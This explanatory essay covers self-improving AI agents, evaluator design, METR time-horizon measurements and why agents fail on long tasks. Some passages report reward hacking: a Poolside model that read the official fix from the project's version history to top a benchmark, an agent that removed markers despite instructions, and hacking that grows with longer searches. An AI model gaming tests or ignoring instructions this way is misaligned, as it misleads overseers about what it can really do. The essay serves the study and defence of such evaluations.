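An agent that starts at 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.9 has 0.3 left to gain. It can improve by 0.02 at most fifteen times, and if it keeps improving indefinitely, its gains must shrink towards zero. Gains can stay above a fixed size forever only if the ceiling keeps rising.

The ceiling depends on the agent's reachable set, meaning all the edits it could produce with its current model, tools and ways of dividing up a task. Extra attempts and longer thinking search this set more thoroughly, while a new tool can enlarge it. For example, an agent might be unable to confirm some of its repairs because one of the project's tests passes and fails at random. If it writes and keeps a script that isolates that test, it can confirm repairs it previously had to abandon, even though its weights have not changed.

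Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee predictable behaviour. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that every model has some best performance that no scaffold can exceed. Freezing the weights keeps that limit in place, but the agent's performance may stay far below it for weeks and then jump when the agent builds a useful tool. AI companies' safety policies schedule new assessments mainly around training, so changes to a scaffold between assessments may go unnoticed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want auditors to track whether a scaffold is extending itself.

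The argument depends on scaffold changes being able to enlarge the reachable set and on each model having a fixed upper limit, but nobody has measured whether either is true. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved with an unchanged model, which is consistent with the first assumption, but the original agent might have solved the same tasks given enough attempts.

The paper's own data do not settle the question. When an agent running on Claude Sonnet repeatedly revised its fixes for 55 bugs, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.029 in the third. That could indicate a fixed set of solvable tasks, but the easy bugs were also gone by then. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, code changes got smaller as the session went on, as they did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose,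 but did not run, an experiment that would settle the question. It would give one model a series of scaffolds, from no tools to tools it can write and keep, and count how many tasks it could solve with each.

#### How many tests are enough?

As an agent's abilities expand, its test set has to grow too. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues borrow a result from statistical learning theory, which in simplified form states that with high probability

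error on new tasks ≤ error on the test set + a term of order √(d/N)

Here N is the number of test specifications, such as bug reports with their tests, and d measures how flexibly the agent can fit its behaviour to arbitrary cases. The error on the test set also counts tasks that the system gets right only narrowly. To halve the last term, people would need about four times as many specifications. If new tools doubled d, they would need about twice as many to keep the term the same. An agent that gains tools while its tests stay the same therefore has more ways to pass them without being generally better.

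The formula limits how large the gap can become, and it does not include the number of rounds. A longer search may still bring the gap closer to that limit, so the formula can be consistent with the workshop finding that longer searches bring more reward hacking.

However, nobody can calculate the limit for a real agent. The value of d for a language model is unknown, and a scaffold that extends itself violates the assumption that d stays fixed. The result also comes from boosting, which keeps all its earlier predictors and combines their votes, whereas a coding agent overwrites its drafts. The formula is a reason to add tests, but a company cannot use it to calculate how many.

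### What the remedies cost

NIST, the US government's standards institute, asks that an evaluation's scoring capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model. Each of the usual remedies helps with part of this and has its own drawbacks.

**Held-out tests and private scores.** A held-out test contains tasks that the agent never sees. AIDE² grades its agents by private scores throughout its search, so an agent cannot tailor its program directly to the data used to grade it. But the agent also cannot use those data to guide its work, and they gradually become less reliable as a test, because each decision based on a private score leaks a little information about them into the search. When about 100 versions are compared by the same score, one may also be selected because it scored well by chance, which is why Srikanth and colleagues needed their four further benchmarks.

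Hidden tests don't help when an agent can get the answers another way. A coding model from the company Poolside suddenly rose to first place on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of much larger models. Poolside became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, the company explains in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. The project files still contained their version history, including the official fix, and the model had looked it up. Removing the history was easy, but Poolside then found other kinds of cheating, some of which could not be prevented by changing the benchmark alone.

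**Evaluators the agent cannot edit.** Prime Intellect's agents could write only in their own folder, and a program they could not change checked each claim. Before running a kernel, the set-up in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* rejects it if it alters the timing or evaluation code. The set-up also includes an instruction to avoid shortcuts but does not rely on the model following it, which seems wise given that another agent removed the markers despite being told not to.

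Locking an evaluator also preserves its mistakes. One scoring script in the AIDE² experiment failed every case in a task if a single case crashed. The final agent sensibly added a patch that prevented this. But tampering would also have raised the score, and a loop that uses only scores can't distinguish tampering from a repair. If people lock the evaluator, they have to find such faults themselves.

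One way to check an evaluator is to run it on answers known to be right. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did this before their experiment and found that their scorer rejected the correct fix for 23 of 50 bugs. Without the check, they would have blamed the model for these failures. This check can't be used on an open research problem, because nobody has a correct answer to test.

Adding new tests can close loopholes and give a better agent something to learn from, as when Recursive tightened its checks. But scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable, so the system has to test earlier versions again. For an archive of 80 agents, 100 new tasks mean 8,000 more attempts. Someone also has to write the tasks, and when models do this, they tend to settle on a narrow range that earns them rewards, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*.

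The easiest remedy is self-criticism, in which the agent reviews its own work. In the workshop study, the researchers triggered this review at random or after a suspicious jump in the score. It reduced reward hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 points in some set-ups, but had no consistent effect on the algorithm contests, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

### What can replace human judgement?

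People could avoid many of these problems by examining every change, but then the loop would run at their speed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, therefore treats every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". It ranks the available signals by how far a system can trust them:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
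| Formal verification | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Applies to few tasks |
| Results of running the work | Software tests, benchmarks | Work can pass and still be wrong |
| A trained judge | A language model that grades answers | Has biases of its own, and agents can learn to please it |
| The model's own assessment | How confident it is in an answer | Often most misleading when the model is confidently wrong |

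The survey finds that systems have improved themselves most where the signal of improvement was strongest. For the weakest signal, it describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. New content per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly rephrased what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

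The survey goes further and claims that the quality of the signal is "exactly" the limit of the loop. The evidence does not support a link that precise, and the survey itself calls the pattern qualitative. ELITE, which chooses changes by having a model read the code, nearly matched methods that ran full tests, even though its signal ranks lower. AIDE² seems to have reduced reward hacking on kernels, which its score never measured. A loop can sometimes produce improvements that its evaluator does not measure, but nobody can count on them, because the evaluator would not detect their loss.

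Signals are weakest for the choice of what to research. Researchers can at least test how well models judge whether a proposed project is sound, which is part of that choice. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the survey, compares models' judgments of 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, with human reviewers' ratings. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. A self-improving laboratory that relied on such a judge would use much of its computing power on unsound projects.

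The other part is deciding which questions to consider and recognising when an old one is no longer worth pursuing. None of the four signals covers this, because each assesses work on a question already chosen. The survey calls the resulting failure "frame lock-in". A loop can have a reliable evaluator, fresh tests and steadily rising scores, and still be working on a problem that no longer matters. Unlike reward hacking and loss of variety, this failure leaves no trace in the data the loop already collects, so detecting it requires somebody to judge the goal by a standard from outside the loop.

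## How long can agents work on their own?

People who make claims about long-running agents often mix up three quantities: how long a person would need for the task, how long the agent runs by the clock, and how long it goes without human correction. Suppose a bug would take a skilled programmer eight hours to fix, and an agent fixes it in one hour, stopping every twenty minutes to ask its user what the program is supposed to do. The task is eight hours long and the run lasts one hour, but the agent works alone for only twenty minutes at a time.

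A long run can consist of short tasks. Weco's AIDE² ran for eight days, but its work consisted of 99 separate rewrites, and a fixed rule determined which to keep. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be divided among 1,000 people. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

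The agents that worked on the two NeurIPS questions had almost no human help for six days, but experts rejected both papers. Recursive self-improvement needs agents that can work for days without correction and still get the work right. The most systematic measurements, though, are of task length.

### How METR measures task length

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR arrives at it in five steps:

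1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
2. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process.
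3. **Check the scores.** A program scores each attempt. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff look for signs of reward hacking, and people review the suspicious runs.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the agent's probability of success for each task length.
5. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

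The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which works out as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do. The agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The people METR hires for comparison have never seen the project before, and somebody who works on the same code every day would often need less time.

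### From four minutes to a working week

These are METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models since 2024:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
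| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for 2025 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. METR corrected an error in its analysis in March 2026, so its current figures differ slightly from the original ones. For instance, it first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours.

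From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2023, the doubling time on the new tasks is 131 days, and for those released since 2024 it is 89 days. The old tasks give 165 and 109 days, so part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The slowdown had not arrived by 20 November 2026, when METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that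 take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or still tenfold a year.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed this easier range in 2024, which probably makes the doubling time since then look shorter than it should.

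The later growth is harder to explain away because all of it was above the easy stretch. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in about a year, doubling every three to four months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the horizon would have doubled about every five months.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two figures imply that β is about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The reasons why agents fail more on longer tasks are the subject of the next section. Extending the same curve to higher reliability gives these lengths:

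| Chance of success | Task length for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the horizon clearly gets shorter as the required success rate rises, so an agent that can sometimes do a day's work may still need supervision on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

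The horizon that matters depends on what happens after a failure. If a program reliably detects failures, a 50% success rate can be enough, since the system can discard a bad attempt and try again. Unattended work without such a check needs far higher reliability. If an improvement cycle has ten tasks in a row, each dependent on the one before, a 50% success rate per task means the whole cycle succeeds about once in a thousand times. At 80% per task, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 99%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Without a check, even the 80% horizon therefore overstates how long agents can work unattended.

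Retrying also helps less than the average success rate suggests. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Repeated attempts could help only with the rest. On the tasks it always fails, an agent needs a different approach or a person's help.

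### How exact are the figures?

METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. In January 2026, 31 of its 228 tasks would have taken a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hardest took about 30 hours. METR can't tell where an agent starts to fail without tasks that the agent fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the interval around its estimate extends to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

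Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. The November update has longer tasks, but according to Faisal most of its human times are estimates. The estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is therefore rougher than the estimate of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

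Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time as well.

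A larger problem is the kind of task METR uses. The tasks are self-contained and have a clear standard of success, because a program has to score the results. Real work often lacks both qualities. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. In another study, listed in its *Notes*, METR asked the maintainers of software projects to review agent-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

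METR's November update adds tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

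### How agents do on companies' own work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, whose tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Being able to carry out such a task is different from doing it dependably. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

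| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

A METR-style curve fitted to the two October figures gives a 50% success rate for tasks of about two hours and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes. For March, the same method gives 50 minutes and 13 minutes. So the 50% point more than doubled in seven months while the 80% point hardly moved. The 80% points are rough guesses, because there are only two figures for each month and none for tasks under two hours. If they are approximately right, agents have become much better at long tasks but not much safer to leave unsupervised on short ones.

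In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, draws the stronger conclusion that METR's chart badly misleads people about both the current abilities of AI and their growth. He compares horizons based on the chart with OpenAI's and Google's own data. At 80% success, the horizons based on the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

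Naam's comparison does show that readers should not take METR's horizon as the length of a typical office task. The exact ratios are less certain, because he inferred the horizons from the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks instead of using METR's direct measurements. Success also means something different in the two cases, because a METR task has a known solution, whereas an employee may give an agent a task that is unclear or even impossible. If 15% of the employees' tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may be unclear or impossible.

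In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Even so, people are giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise, during the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. That share includes users whether or not the agent completed the task.

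### Projects that run for days or weeks

Agents have nevertheless completed some projects far longer than any in METR's original tests. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark that Epoch AI built to find the largest software project AI can complete on its own. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, a job that can take a person weeks.

Such a job is long but unusually well defined, because the new program should produce the same output as the original for the same input. An agent can therefore find its own mistakes by comparing the two. In SpecBench, by contrast, agents had no original to compare with, and one large program failed every hidden test. Success on a test like MirrorCode shows that an agent can keep a large body of code consistent over a long project, but not that it could have decided what the program should do.

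Three projects in 2026 had the same advantage. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher's direction, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A proof checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, verified the proof. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents did not have to find out whether it was true.

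In October the company Axiom Math also produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to translate it, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, which the agents had to repair.

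The third project was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days while one engineer supervised. The Rust compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules on types and memory, and the old version of Bun shows how the new one should behave. Together, these checks are weaker than a proof checker, because two programs can agree on every tested input and still differ on others.

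The 11 and 24 days are elapsed time. People directed or supervised the agents in all three projects, so none of them is evidence that agents can go that long without correction. No single agent had to complete a task of that length, either. A large proof consists of thousands of smaller results, and a large program of files and functions. Once somebody has divided up the work, many agents can do the pieces in parallel, and each piece may be well within an agent's time horizon.

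An automatic check makes this division safe. If an agent fails to prove a result, the checker rejects the attempt and another agent can try. A 50% success rate therefore means that more attempts are needed, but no later result will depend on a false one. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

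Some of the work of building AI has these features. An agent that speeds up a kernel or moves training code to a new language can check its work against the old version, but an agent choosing its next experiment has nothing like that to check against. The agents working on the NeurIPS questions gave up too soon, and no program could have detected that.

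## Why do agents fail more on longer tasks, and what reduces the failures?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If no proof checker or similar tool catches the mistake, it can spoil all the work that follows.

### The arithmetic of many steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody repairs an error, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

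Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula round to find the longest task that an agent completes with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. An agent's time horizon can therefore grow tenfold from a gain of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps.

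None of the formula's assumptions hold in real work. Some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, one error can lead to the next, and agents repair some of their mistakes.

### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. Instead of counting steps, he assumed that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

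p(t) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By the same rule, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task has an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 5 hours and a 99% chance of finishing a 14-minute task.

When Ord proposed the rule, it fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fits later models much worse:

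| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |

The figures for Opus 4.5 are METR's first estimates, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Given their results on long tasks, both Opus models fail far more often on short ones than they would if their failure rate were constant.

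Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, which implied that every model's failure rate falls as the task proceeds. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

A simpler possible explanation for the mismatch is that the agent's failure rate varies between tasks but stays constant within each one. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 100 hours on the half of tasks that suit it well and one hour on the rest. Averaged over all tasks, it would have a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, less than half of the 95 minutes that a single constant rate would predict from the same 50% horizon. Most of its failures on short work would come from the unsuitable tasks, while nearly all its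 successes on long work would come from the suitable ones.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the results are compatible with a constant failure rate within each task, and even with a rising one. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth. No measurement of this kind, however exact, can show that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

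Tasks seem to differ in this way, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results suggested. In an analysis that Zhao cites, an agent's repeated attempts at the same METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes therefore probably averages over tasks it almost always completes and tasks it almost never does. If users could tell the two kinds apart in advance, they could leave the agent alone with the first kind for much longer.

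It is even harder to estimate how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 10 minutes, while METR's curve extrapolates to about 20 seconds. The more flexible curve can give a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, and Ord points out that the data do not favour either curve.

### Does one error lead to another?

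A long task requires planning (deciding what to do next) and execution (doing it). To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns.

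Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers changed the record of earlier turns that the model saw. When the record was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect on turn 100. Models did worse when the record contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no less susceptible. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

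These models answered directly, without working through the problem first. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Most agents now run on reasoning models, so the original effect largely no longer applies. The step counts are also out of date. In 2025, GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 of these additions in one turn, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, could do 432.

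Later tests show that reasoning did not remove every problem. Zhao gave two small reasoning models chains of simple calculations, in which each result feeds into the next. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version began with the same 24. Qwen3-8B got those shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in chains of 96 steps than in chains of 48.

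Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in performance came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). Asking for more steps made little difference. Within the 48-step chains, the model also failed much more in the second half than it would have at a constant failure rate. So the same step can be harder simply because it belongs to a longer task, contrary to the assumption behind pⁿ. Larger models may be less sensitive to such small additions.

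Errors still come in clusters in a more realistic setting. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that serve simulated customers of an online shop. After an agent got one required change to the shop's database wrong, it had a more than 60% chance of getting a later one wrong, with every scaffold tested. The first error may not have caused the later one, since a confusing request can produce both.

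### A million steps without an error

Finding and repairing mistakes reduces failures on long tasks more than anything else. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps and the agent redoes them correctly, only about one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance rises to 90%. Without the check, the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors to do as well.

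Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER makes each of them in the same way:

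1. It asks a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for a single move. The model sees the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It asks the same question again until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning move and the new position to the next request.

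If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case, a required lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

For a model that is wrong once in a thousand moves, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
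| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER solved the puzzle without error. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra votes per move.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so MAKER throws suspect answers away. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, because the model had usually become confused. When the researchers instead corrected badly formatted answers and counted them, more moves started with two wrong votes. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

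Few research tasks can be divided this way. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and supplied the strategy, so the model never had to come up with an approach. The puzzle's current position also contains all the information needed for the next request, whereas a researcher choosing an experiment draws on weeks of earlier results. Voting requires answers that match, and two good designs for an experiment are rarely identical. Three votes on a month-long training run would use three months of computing.

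Most importantly, voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. The agents that worked on the two NeurIPS questions gave up on promising ideas after small tests, and more agents with the same habit would have voted to give up too. Meyerson and colleagues accept that voting may be unable to remove some of the uncertainty in steps that require insight. They have begun to let models divide up a problem themselves, and early results on multiplying large numbers are promising, but that task has one right answer.

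### What an agent remembers

MAKER needs no memory, but most long tasks require it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. As a run gets longer, the scaffold has to leave out some of the text, summarise it or move it to files.

Keeping an agent's full history in its context works poorly even when the history fits. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023, put all its plans and results into its context. Within an hour it was rereading old plans and repeating finished work.

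Summaries are shorter, but whatever writes them has to guess what will matter later. An agent might reduce a failed experiment to the note "larger batches make training worse" and leave out that it tested only one tiny model. A week later, it couldn't tell from its notes that bigger models were still untested. Notes also go out of date. A list of which file contains which function becomes misleading as soon as the agent reorganises the code.

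A popular remedy is to start each round in a fresh session and carry over only two files, one with the plan and one with the lessons learned. This removes clutter from the context but makes the agent depend on those files being right. More elaborate memory systems have been disappointing on CL-BENCH, a benchmark described in the same essay that runs each series of tasks with and without a memory system. Leaving earlier work in the model's context beat every dedicated memory product, and the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

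#### Recuris

Yu and colleagues designed a system called Recuris to stop agents from losing track of unfinished work. In one example, a customer wants to return two skateboards and a smart watch and exchange an e-reader. An ordinary agent promises to take care of it but doesn't process the returns or the exchange.

Recuris keeps a list of goals outside the conversation and marks each one as pending, done or blocked. A goal counts as done only when the shop's software returns a matching receipt, even if the model has reported it done. Recuris also stores skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs. When the model drafts a change to the database, the scaffold holds it back, shows the model the relevant skill and lets it redraft the change.

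On the shop tasks, this raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%. It helped in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark, though often only slightly. Opus 5's success rate on airline bookings, already 89.5%, rose by one point.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered on the shop tasks:

| Version | Success rate |
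|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 58.1% |
| Skills only | 60.1% |
| All skills in the prompt, model decides when to use them | 65.6% |
| Checked list of goals only | 82.0% |
| Both, as in Recuris | 83.6% |

The checked list accounts for nearly all of the gain. Agents looked up 88% to 98% of the information they needed at every task length, so they mostly understood what to do. But when a task required changes to the database, the ordinary agent made none 42% of the time, compared with 16% for Recuris. The gain was between 17 and 45 points in each of four task-length groups, and it did not steadily shrink as tasks got longer.

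The timing of a check also mattered. One component of Recuris reviewed the agent's claims after the agent had acted and rejected 172 unsupported ones. Removing this component made no measurable difference, because the database had already changed. A check before the action added 13.5 points on the airline tasks.

A research goal such as "find out why training became unstable" has no equivalent of the receipt that confirms a return order. An agent could therefore mark the goal complete on weak evidence, and the mistake would stay on the list. Recuris can also improve its memory from past failures, but in 13 attempts on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have little in common, it produced no update that passed its tests.

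### Is the model or the scaffold at fault?

Recuris made the same models much more reliable by changing only what surrounded them. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that faulty reasoning caused the smallest share of failures in another system, LIFE-HARNESS. The rest came from problems such as badly formed commands, misunderstood tools and cluttered context.

The original study supports a more limited conclusion. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, sorted failed runs into four groups:

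- The agent expressed a sensible action in a form that the software could not execute, for instance by writing a command as ordinary text.
- It used a tool for the wrong purpose or in the wrong order.
- It repeated itself or got stuck.
- It reasoned badly.

They checked for these in this order and stopped at the first that applied, so a run with both a malformed command and bad reasoning counted as a malformed command. The method therefore tends to undercount reasoning errors. All the runs came from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and the most common kind of failure varied between environments.

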